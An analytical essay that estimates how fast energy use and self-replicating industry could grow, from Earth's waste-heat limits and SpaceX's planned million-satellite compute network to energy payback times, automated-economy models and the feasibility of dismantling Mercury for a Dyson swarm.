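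Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. At f = 0.01, waste heat would reach 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as those gases trap today, and cutting carbon emissions to zero would not reduce it.

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds for serious damage. The lower is a rapid warming of 6 kelvin, which could collapse global biodiversity, according to one set of ecological models. The higher is a surface temperature of about 330 kelvin, or 42 kelvin of warming, at which a "moist greenhouse" sets in and the planet can lose much of its water. Energy use would reach the first threshold after 9 doublings from today's level and the second after 12, which would take about 270 and 365 years at 2.3% growth a year.

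They conclude that a planet like Earth would lose habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years of the start of exponential growth if energy use grew by about 1% a year. For Earth, that start is 1800. The thousand years is a round figure, since their formula gives about 970 years for the 6-kelvin threshold and nearly 1,200 for the moist greenhouse. Even an efficiency gain that cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by 90% would delay either threshold by only 3.3 doublings, or one century at 2.3% growth a year.

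Solar panels on the ground differ because they use sunlight that has already reached Earth. Most of it would have become heat anyway. The panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover and absorb light that would have gone back into space. If the surroundings reflect a fraction A of the sunlight and the panels reflect Aₛ, the added heat is

(A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

for each watt that the panels absorb. With A at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, this is 0.3 watts.

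That figure understates the heat added by real panels, because it treats every absorbed watt as useful. Black panels with an efficiency of 20% must absorb 5 watts to produce 1 watt of electricity, so they would add 1.5 watts of heat. A nuclear plant releases about 3 watts in total for the same electricity. The heat that panels add depends on where they are placed, and falls to zero on ground as dark as the panels.

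Ground solar also cannot exceed the sunlight that reaches Earth. By the same formula, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 kelvin. Supplying an equal amount of power from fusion would warm it by about 72 kelvin, to a surface temperature of 86 °C. To keep Earth habitable, a civilization would have to move most of its energy use off the planet after 6 to 9 doublings if it uses non-solar sources, or a few more if it uses ground solar. At least 30 of the 44 doublings have to take place in space.

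### Where solar power stands now

The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 1.9 TW of solar capacity worldwide at the end of 2024, roughly a third more than a year earlier. Capacity is what panels produce in full sunshine. Because of night, clouds and low sun, average output in 2024 was about 0.24 TW, or a little over 1% of the world's energy use. That average output would have to double about 50 times to equal the Sun's whole output.

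Solar generation has recently doubled about every three years, and if that continued, it would equal the world's present energy use in under twenty years. But solar has grown quickly by taking a larger share of the world's energy use, which grows slowly. Once solar supplies most of that energy, it can grow only as fast as demand does.

### SpaceX's million satellites

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to deploy Starmind, a system of up to a million solar-powered satellites that would run AI computations in Earth orbit. In a statement quoted in TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026), the FCC said the system would bring humanity "closer to a Kardashev II civilisation". The comparison came from SpaceX, which called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization"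 in its application, quoted in an earlier FCC notice (2026).

SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and half a million by November 2038. Xinhua's *U.S. grants SpaceX to deploy 1 mln satellites for data centers* (2026) and TechSpot say the full million must be operating by November 2040, but Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all.

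SpaceX's *Starmind* page has listed 150 kilowatts of peak power and 120 kilowatts of average power for the computers on each first-generation satellite. At peak, the computers on a million satellites would use 1.5 × 10^11 watts, or 150 gigawatts. That is about 4 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output, so the fleet's power use would have to double 51 times to match it.

SpaceX has since raised the specification. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), on a car-accessory seller's blog, gives Elon Musk's new figures as about 250 kilowatts peak and 160 average, while Ya Libnan cites an average of 175 from SpaceX's page. Using any of these figures changes the count by less than one doubling. Counting the sunlight the panels intercept, instead of the electricity the computers use, would lower the count to about 49.

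The plan is huge by the standards of today's space industry. Even at the original average of 120 kilowatts per satellite, the fleet would use about two and a half times as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2024. It would multiply the output of the solar panels now in orbit by about 5,000, or 12 doublings, based on Wright's rough estimate of those panels. That estimate is probably too low because SpaceX's Starlink network has grown, but even if the true figure is ten times higher, the increase would still be 9 doublings.

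Launching the million satellites between 2028 and 2040 would mean putting about 60 times as much mass into orbit each year as all the world's rockets did in 2025, not counting replacements. At the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX has listed, each satellite would weigh about 2 tons, so the fleet would weigh about 2 million tons. All the world's rockets put about 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025, according to a SpaceX figure reported in TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*.

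The fleet's 150 gigawatts would increase human energy use by less than 1% and raise humanity's rating on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale by only about 0.0003. The FCC's "closer" is literally true, but it would be true of any new power station. Starmind would largely avoid the waste-heat limit on Earth, as a much larger system would need to, because its satellites would use their power in orbit, radiate the heat there and send down only data.

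SpaceX has described larger plans. According to Space Connect, the company calculates in its application that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing annually, with a path to 1 TW a year from Earth. Musk has also proposed building satellites on the Moon and launching them with an electromagnetic track. He says in Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* that this could add 500 to 1,000 TW a year and capture "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power".

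If factories added 1,000 terawatts (TW) of capacity each year, 50 times present human energy use, the total would reach 10^16 watts in ten years, which is Type 1 on Sagan's scale. But at that constant rate, capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take almost 4 billion years, even if no satellite ever wore out. If the factories instead doubled their production every year, starting from 1,000 TW, they would reach 1% in about 32 years.

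## How quickly solar collectors can repay the energy that built them

Energy payback time also limits how fast a swarm can grow. This is the time a collector must run to repay the energy used to build and install it.

Suppose that a fleet of collectors supplies all of an economy's energy, and the economy spends all of that energy on more collectors. If T now stands for the payback time, each collector produces enough energy in a time T to build one more. The growth rate of the fleet's output therefore cannot exceed

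r = 1/T

and its doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693 × T. A payback time of one year allows a growth rate of 1 per year, which means a doubling every 8.3 months. The doubling takes less than a year because new collectors start contributing before the year is over.

Other uses of energy slow the growth. If the economy puts only half its output into new collectors, the limit on the growth rate falls to 0.5 per year and the doubling time becomes 17 months. Wear matters much less while growth is fast. By the time a collector wears out after 30 years, the fleet has become trillions of times larger, so replacing that collector takes almost none of the fleet's output.

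A solar industry can grow faster than its own panels' output allows if it gets energy from elsewhere. Around 2008 the industry was expanding so quickly that it used about 75% more energy than its panels produced, and other power stations made up the difference. Large solar installations now repay their energy in about a year. At that payback time, a fleet that grows by a third each year uses a little under 30% of its output for expansion.

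### A delay before the first output

The limit of 1/T assumes that a collector starts working as soon as the economy spends the energy to build it. In practice, mining, manufacturing, transport and installation take time. If the delay is d, the energy for the collectors that start up today came from the smaller fleet of a time d ago. That fleet was smaller by a factor of e^(−rd), so the growth rate must satisfy

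r = e^(−rd) / T

The rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the earlier fleet smaller relative to today's. Solving the equation numerically gives these doubling times:

| Delay | Payback time of 1 year | Payback time of 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 7 days |
| 10 days | 8.5 months | 12 days |
| 30 days | 9 months | 20 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 96 days |
| 5 years | 31 months | 11 months |

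The delay largely determines the growth rate when it is much longer than the payback time, and hardly matters when it is much shorter. The Mercury model discussed in the next section uses a delay of five years. With that delay, cutting the payback time from a year to ten days makes growth less than three times as fast.

### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

Making solar panels also takes metals, machine tools, factories and labour. In his 2026 series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder calculates how fast an entire economy could reproduce itself if AI and robots did all the work. Binder trained as a physicist and is a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

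He starts from input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from the others, such as the dollars of steel and electricity that go into each dollar's worth of cars. Other official tables record each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

Let x be the list of every industry's annual output. Three matrices describe what that output requires: A gives the goods that production uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of buildings and equipment. If nobody consumes anything, all remaining output goes into expansion:

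x − Ax − Dx = gBx

Here g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry. One particular mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output positive, and its g is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute this maximum.

With a single industry, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose each dollar of annual output requires a dollar of buildings and equipment, uses 40 cents of inputs and wears out 10 cents of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for expansion, so the industry can grow at 0.5 per year and double in 1.4 years.

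Binder uses 2017 US data for 398 industries and adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace human workers. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's operating hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 years.

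The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds energy requirements to the model. "Emergency operation" means running every plant day and night with normal stops for maintenance. The last column shows the doubling time with no stops at all.

| Costs included so far | Emergency operation | No downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years | 0.50 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
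| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.58 years |
| Construction and transport delays | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
| Consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The last row assumes that people consume a little under half of the output that could have gone into growth. Binder expects competition between firms and countries to push reinvestment higher.

Later in the series, he removes the offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers. The maximum growth rate rises to 1.15 per year, a doubling every 7 months, though construction delays reduce it to 0.88 even at the fastest demonstrated building speeds. If the same economy ran entirely on electricity from today's large solar installations, the maximum would be 0.48 per year, a doubling every 17 months, before accounting for construction delays.

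Solar power stations take much longer to reproduce themselves than the fossil-fuelled plants they replace. Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, meaning how long its existing plant must run to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. For electricity, it rises from about 30 days with the present economy's mix to 1.6 years in the solar economy. For steel, machine tools and computing, it is between 10 and 30 days in both economies. No economy can grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on, so electricity alone limits the solar economy's growth rate to 0.64 per year.

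When Binder sets the cost of all energy to zero, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every 5.5 months. The industries that make machines and metals then limit growth.

### A solar system designed to double quickly

Most solar panels are meant to last 25 years or more. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel's output even a few years from now is negligible compared with the total output of all panels by then, so the energy used to make it last longer is wasted. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, therefore designs a solar power system with the least material that could work for one year.

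His panel is a plastic film of about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth of the mass of a conventional glass-covered panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a micrometre thick. Machines would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down.

Making a square metre of this film with today's processes would take about 4.1 megajoules. A square metre of ground in a sunny place receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. The film would convert about 40 watts of that into electricity, so it would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours.

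Cables and voltage converters bring the payback time to 1.7 days for power used nearby. Sending the power 1,000 kilometres raises it to 12.3 days, because the towers and conductors of the transmission line take far more energy to make than the film does.

For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but the ore is almost free. Storage lengthens the payback time of a local system to 4.3 days. It shortens the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system to 10.4 days, because a line that carries a steady current needs less metal than one built for the midday peak.

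These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories. Binder's example is a cell for smelting aluminium, which takes 2.6 terajoules to build. The metal it produces in a year takes about 62 terajoules to make, so the metal from 16 days of production takes as much energy to make as the cell took to build. Spread over decades of production, the energy used to build the cell would be trivial. But in an economy that grows at a rate g, the average age of equipment is only 1/g, so the energy used to build each factory is spread over much less output.

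Binder adds up this cost for 36 industrial processes. The payback time becomes T + gK, where K measures how much factory equipment the system needs. Since g cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth is

g = (√(T² + 4K) − T) / 2K

For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, T is 10.4 days and K is 154 days squared. The maximum growth rate is 0.054 per day, a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

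| System | Payback time (days) | Doubling time from payback alone (days) | With factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Local, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

The results are for factories that stand next to one another. If every step in the supply chain involved up to 12 days of transport, the doubling times would still range from about ten days to a month. Better chemistry offers limited further gains, because today's processes use only three to four times the thermodynamic minimum energy for making these materials.

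### Which materials run short

Caesium and iodine, which the perovskite layers contain, would run short first. According to Binder's figures, known reserves of caesium would support at most about 60 terawatts (TW) of output, and those of iodine about 70 TW. Humanity now uses 20 TW. Seawater holds far more iodine than these reserves. More caesium would be harder to find, but Binder thinks collectors could use absorbers that don't contain it.

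Reserves of tin and nickel would run out at around 500 TW, and copper reserves at about 1,100 TW. Binder's figures show that known copper resources, a broader category than reserves, would run out with panels covering less than a third of Earth's land. His statement that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land is therefore true only if undiscovered deposits are included. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so the shortage might not stop growth.

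Covering all of Earth's land with this film would supply about 6,000 TW, close to Murphy's figure of 7,000 TW for land-based solar power. That is about 300 times present human energy use, or just over 8 doublings. At 16 days per doubling, a system that already matched present energy use would cover the land in a little over four months. It would need another 36 doublings to capture the Sun's whole output.

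### Robots, learning curves and animals

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar approached the question by considering robots in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Using two rough calculations, they estimated that robots built with present-day hardware would take about a year to double in number once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

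One estimate uses US manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all the new value became capital, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's productivity. It would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and doing so quickly, would lengthen the payback time to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour might then halve that time.

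The second calculation is weaker because it relies on today's wages, which would change if robots were plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar also give it less weight. Their appendix concludes that the initial doubling time is likely "a few years", so "about a year" is less firm than it appears. Binder's more detailed model supports the same order of magnitude, but the methods are not fully independent because Binder suggested the manufacturing-capital approach to Davidson and Hadshar.

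Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. They find no trustworthy curve for robots but, based on data from other industries, expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings each time, and the initial doubling time was one year, the first 12 doublings would take about 5.6 years. By then the doubling time would be 23 days.

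Using learning curves this way is a serious problem because they measure falling costs, and much of the past fall came from replacing workers with machines. That makes goods cheaper when labour is expensive, but it requires more equipment for each unit of output. Technical progress has made the US economy richer, but it has also made its equipment slower to reproduce. When Binder applied his method to US tables going back to 1947, he found that the maximum growth rate with free labour had more than halved over seven decades.

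This history also suggests that growth could be faster once robots make labour cheap, because older methods that use more labour and less machinery would become attractive again. Binder estimates that the best existing and historical methods would allow a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could rebuild an industrial economy. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson later discussed the case for weekly doublings with the philosopher Will MacAskill in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

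Fruit flies and rats show that complex bodies can reproduce quickly when food is plentiful, but they rely on plants to capture sunlight for them. Algae capture their own, so they are a better comparison for an industry that must also build its own energy supply. The fastest algae double every couple of hours on sunlight, but as Binder notes, they cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or move energy over long distances.

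Energy payback also rules out some of the faster extrapolations. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that Earth could support about 10^14 robots using 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. By extending learning curves over that range, they get a doubling time of a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. Binder's lightest system could not double in less than about seven hours, even if making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy. With realistic processing delays, it would take almost a day. A solar-powered industry of this kind could therefore match the conservative estimate at best.

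### Limits outside the energy supply

Binder's doubling times of 9 to 23 days are upper limits on the speed of growth, because he obtains them by counting only the energy system and the factories that build it. Each constraint he added back could only slow the growth. His results therefore show that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling within a month, but not that any economy could do so.

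Robots and computer chips may be harder to multiply than power stations. They require long supply chains and very precise manufacturing, which Binder finds difficult to analyse from basic physics. Chip production is a small share of the equipment in his model, and he argues that extra capacity can compensate for slow production. Critics reply that more spending may not speed up such a complicated industry much. Binder has not studied the question in detail, and he groups many kinds of chip together in his tables, which could hide a shortage of the most advanced ones.

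Nobody has built the solar power system he describes. Perovskite cells of the type he chose have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and he assumes 25% for large sheets that must survive a year outdoors. Researchers have run the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Claude sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Its design for the delivery vehicles needs only about a nineteenth as much capital as present-day trucking. If the whole system needed as much capital as today's industry does, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 32, not counting delays.

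However, payback and growth would still be fast even with large errors in the panel design. If the film took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would rise from 10.4 days to about 26. Durability matters even less. In a fleet that doubles every 16 days, panels that failed after two months instead of a year would cut the growth rate by only about a tenth, because most panels would be less than two months old.

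Present-day economies could not start growing at anything like these speeds because they make too many consumer goods and too few machines that make other machines. Binder models the transition using today's production methods, with half of output reinvested and a half-year delay for construction. In this model, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

All these estimates also assume full automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people limit output. In the essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, so a self-expanding swarm would need machines to take over the remaining tasks near the start of its growth.

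Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder calculates what factories could do if their owners reinvested nearly everything, and we cannot infer from this whether they would.

### What changes in space

A collector at Earth's distance from the Sun can face it all the time, so each square metre receives almost seven times the 200 watts that Binder assumes for the ground. If his film worked equally well in space, in about four hours it would produce as much energy as was used to make it. It would need no batteries for the night and no protection from moisture, which accounts for almost a third of the energy used to make the film.

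Sunlight is nearly seven times stronger at Mercury's distance from the Sun than at Earth's, but a lone flat collector there would settle at about 530 kelvin (260 °C), hot enough to melt the polyethylene on the back of Binder's film. Plastic makes up two-thirds of the film's mass, so collectors close to the Sun would need a different design. They would also have to withstand radiation, although a collector with such a short payback time could be worthwhile even if radiation destroyed it within months. Its remains would then have to be cleared away or recycled.

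Launching the film from Earth would take more energy than making it. Escaping Earth's gravity requires at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, or about 6 megajoules for each square metre of film. Even if rockets used ten times that minimum, the film would repay the energy for both its manufacture and its launch in less than three days. Launch capacity is a much tighter constraint than energy. The world's rockets put 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025, equivalent to about 30 square kilometres of film. That much film would produce 8 gigawatts, or 0.04% of present human energy use, even if none of the mass went to cables, steering or radiators.

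A swarm would therefore need to make most of its collectors from material already in space, and energy would have to reach the factories making them. If the swarm beamed its power through receivers as inefficient as the one Soref simulated, only 15% would arrive, and the payback time would be almost seven times as long. Factories mounted on the collectors would avoid this loss but would need a steady supply of raw material.

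Distance also adds delay. The lowest-energy path from Mercury's orbit to Earth's takes about 105 days. If collectors with a payback time of ten days spent 105 days in transit, their number could double no faster than every 41 days, compared with 7 days if they started work at once. This favours placing the early collectors close to the mines and factories that produce them.

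## Building a swarm from the material of Mercury

Mercury is the usual proposed source of material for a Dyson swarm. It is mostly metal, it has almost no atmosphere, and its escape velocity is only 4.25 kilometres per second, compared with 11.2 for Earth. Collectors built nearby would receive sunlight almost seven times as strong as Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that automated machines could take the whole planet apart in 31 years.

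Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, needed a swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies in their paper on why we see no sign of aliens. Section 4 of their preprint describes the engineering, but the journal version cuts that section to a paragraph. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly reach. The rest of their analysis depends on two assumptions: that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do, including building more machines.

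### What the model assumes

Machines on Mercury dig up rock, which is launched into space by a mass driver, a long track that accelerates loads with magnets. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Starting array, on Mercury's surface | 1 square kilometre |
| Sunlight converted and delivered to Mercury | one-third |
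| Share of delivered power that lifts rock | one-tenth |
| Energy to lift a kilogram off the planet | about 9 megajoules |
| Time from rock to working collector | 5 years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | half |
| Mass of collector per square metre | 3.92 kilograms |

Armstrong and Sandberg obtained the last figure by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, not from a collector design. It corresponds to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. They think a real collector would more likely be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in shape by struts.

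It is optimistic to assume that the swarm delivers a third of the sunlight it catches. Component figures in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* imply that the conversion steps at the two ends of a microwave link pass on between 42% and 80% of the power. Even at 80%, the collectors would have to convert at least 42% of the light they caught, more than the best silicon-based tandem cells can. The energy allowed for mining and refining, however, is generous at about 160 megajoules per kilogram of finished collector, four times what Binder estimates for making his plastic solar film.

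The power also has to arrive as a beam from a transmitter. Mirrors alone could not supply enough, because they cannot make a target brighter than the Sun's surface. That limits reflected sunlight on Mercury to about 5 × 10^21 watts, roughly a hundredth of the power required by the end of the modeled process. When a critic raised this, Sandberg replied that the model assumes conversion to electricity or microwaves, which avoids the limit.

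Half of Mercury may be suitable for collectors, but the best material is hard to reach because most of the iron is in the core. The crust is only about 1% iron, with more aluminium (7%), magnesium (10%) and silicon (29%). Armstrong and Sandberg recognise that the first collectors might have to use less iron, and that the core might need cooling before machines could mine it.

### Rebuilding the 31 years

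A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun catches about 9,000 watts. A third of that reaches Mercury, and a tenth of what arrives, about 300 watts, goes to lifting rock. Another square metre of collector weighs 3.92 kilograms and takes 7.84 kilograms of rock to make. Lifting that rock takes 71 megajoules, or 2.7 days at 300 watts.

Each collector can therefore lift the raw material for about 670 more in five years. A complete swarm has 4.2 × 10^16 times the area of the starting array. If power grew 670-fold in each five-year cycle, six cycles would be enough to complete the swarm, close to the published answer.

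This shortcut slightly overestimates how fast the swarm grows. It assumes that all the rock lifted during a cycle is in use by the end of that cycle, which leaves no time to process the rock lifted on the last day. The table allows the full five years for processing every load.

| Year | Collector area (km²) | Power delivered (watts) | Share of the Sun's light caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^-17 |
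| 10 | 670 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^-14 |
| 15 | 2.3 × 10^5 | 7 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^-12 |
| 20 | 5.2 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^-9 |
| 25 | 8.9 × 10^9 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 35 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 50% |

Growth slows from 670-fold in the first productive cycle to about 130-fold in the later ones. On these figures, the last rock leaves Mercury after about 36 years. If machines sort the rock first and lift only the usable half, the time falls to 31.5 years, close to the preprint's 31 years and 85 days. About 98% of the material leaves in the last four years, consistent with the preprint's statement that most of it does.

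When Mercury is gone, well under 1% of the swarm is working, because the rock lifted in the previous five years has not yet been turned into collectors. The last collectors start up five years later, 36 to 41 years after the project begins.

Five years is the delay before a collector starts work, though readers sometimes mistake it for the doubling time. With this delay and a payback time of 2.7 days for lifting, the growth equation for delayed output gives a long-run doubling time of 8.5 months. A complete swarm is 55 doublings from the starting array, which would take about 275 years if each doubling took five years.

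Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Doubling time | Time to lift the material |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint's figures, all rock lifted | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| Only the usable half lifted | 7.6 months | 31.5 years |
| One-tenth as much power for lifting | 13.5 months | 59 years |
| Delay of 10 years, all rock lifted | 15 months | 63 years |
| Delay of 1 year, all rock lifted | 2.3 months | 10 years |

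Armstrong and Sandberg say the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback works. They are right about energy, since a tenfold loss of power less than doubles the time needed. The delay matters much more, and they chose five years without modelling the factories that would have to meet it.

The builders could also start faster by first covering Mercury in solar panels. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that examines the model, estimates the power available before any launch. It puts the sunlight falling on Mercury at 6.5 × 10^15 watts, but the correct figure is 1.7 × 10^17, about the same as Earth receives. The rebuilt model takes more than 18 years to reach that much power. Once the panels were in place, the builders could lift the rest of the planet in about 19 years instead of 36.

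### Heat

The Sun supplies ample energy for taking Mercury apart. Separating all of the planet's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, its binding energy, and the Sun radiates that much in about 80 minutes. The difficulty is using so much power in one place, because any of it that turns to heat on Mercury has to radiate away from the planet's surface.

According to the blog post, the Sun's whole output, turned to heat on Mercury, would raise the surface to 97,000 kelvin. In the model, Mercury never receives that much power, because it is completely dismantled before the swarm is finished. In the 31.5-year version, it receives about 4 × 10^23 watts at the end. If nine-tenths of that became heat at the surface, the temperature there would be about 17,000 kelvin, three times that of the Sun's surface.

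If the builders instead hold the surface at a fixed temperature T, it can radiate AσT⁴ watts, where A is Mercury's surface area, 7.5 × 10^13 square metres. The post assumes one joule of heat for each joule of lifting. The last column below uses the preprint's ratio of nine joules of heat for each joule of lifting.

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Years, half the energy lifts | Years, a tenth lifts |
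|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 | 470 |

Ordinary machinery might conceivably work only under the conditions in the first row. Iron and silicate rock melt at or below about 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest melting points known, melts at about 4,000. The times are also too short because the calculation uses a constant surface area. The planet has less surface to radiate from as it shrinks, which makes every time two-thirds longer if its density is uniform.

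Better launchers alone would not solve the heat problem, because keeping Mercury at 1,000 kelvin at the model's final pace would require the machinery there to waste no more than about one part in 10,000 of the energy it used for lifting. The planet's interior could not absorb the heat either. Warming all of Mercury by 1,000 kelvin would take less than a tenth of its binding energy, and heat travels only about 40 metres through rock in 30 years.

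The objection rules out the 31-year schedule, but it does not apply until late in the project. In the rebuilt model, the surface reaches 1,000 kelvin in about year 23, when the collectors deliver over 200,000 times as much energy as humans use today. After that, launches could continue only at a constant rate.

### Ways around the heat limit

The best reply is to make the collectors lighter. The table assumes a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, with half the energy used for lifting and two kilograms of rock for each kilogram of collector. It gives the shortest time that heat alone allows and excludes the years the swarm needs to grow.

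| Collector mass per square metre | Mass of complete swarm (kg) | Complete swarm | Swarm catching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg | 1.7 × 10^23 | 13,000 years | 220 years |
| 100 g, as in Binder's film | 4.2 × 10^21 | 570 years | 6 years |
| 8 g, iron a micrometre thick | 3.3 × 10^20 | 45 years | 5 months |
| 0.8 g, light enough to hover on sunlight | 3.4 × 10^19 | 4.5 years | 17 days |

The lightest rows leave out most of the equipment a collector would need. An iron film a micrometre thick is only a mirror, and struts, engines and transmitters would add to its mass. Still, a swarm with a mass of 100 grams per square metre would need only a fortieth of the material in the original model. McInnes suggests that slightly conical reflectors could keep themselves facing the Sun, so pointing the mirrors may not need much equipment.

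Using less of the planet also takes less energy. Removing a small fraction α of Mercury takes about 5α/3 of its binding energy, so removing 1% takes less than 2%. At that scale the builders would not have to mine the core, because the crust contains roughly 5 × 10^20 kilograms of aluminium, more than the mass of a complete swarm at 8 grams per square metre.

Moving the swarm inward also saves material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes collectors at ten solar radii, to drive material off the Sun and slow its ageing. It repeats the claim that a feedback loop on Mercury could build such a swarm in decades. It allots 0.7% of Mercury's mass to catching 1% of the Sun's light, but at its stated foil thickness of half a millimetre, that mass would cover the entire sphere at ten solar radii. Lifting that much material would take about 160 years with Mercury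 at 1,000 kelvin. A flat black collector so close to the Sun would reach about 1,500 kelvin, so the swarm would have to consist of mirrors.

Asteroids avoid most of the problem because they are small. For bodies of equal density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius and radiating area with the square, so the time needed to take one apart at a given temperature grows with the cube. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, would take about 15 years at 1,000 kelvin on the blog post's assumptions. The belt's total mass, about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, could form a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun if all of it were usable and the collectors weighed less than 57 grams per square metre. But sunlight in the belt is about one-fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, and the journey inward would take about a year.

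In his reply to critics, Sandberg said he had come to prefer this approach, using lightweight foil held up by sunlight, which cuts the material needed by orders of magnitude: "Mercury is safe, I only need the biggest asteroids." He accepted that waste heat was "by no means trivial" and could slow concentrated mining, and gave this as another reason to mine the asteroid belt in many places. His main worry was how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage. Binder's input-output model addresses that problem for an economy on Earth, but the Mercury model leaves it out.

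Refining the rock in space instead of on Mercury's surface would also remove much of the heat in the preprint's split, which could shorten the times from those in the last column of the temperature table towards those in the column before it. The blog post suggests going further by throwing rock only a few hundred metres up, where a heavy, cup-shaped satellite would catch it in passing and absorb the heat of the impact. The post estimates that about half the energy would be useful, but does not determine how large the satellite must be to survive.

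These replies support the claim that a swarm could be built quickly, but not the original plan to dismantle Mercury in decades. There is little reason to dismantle the planet if the collectors are light, and it cannot be done in that time if they are heavy.

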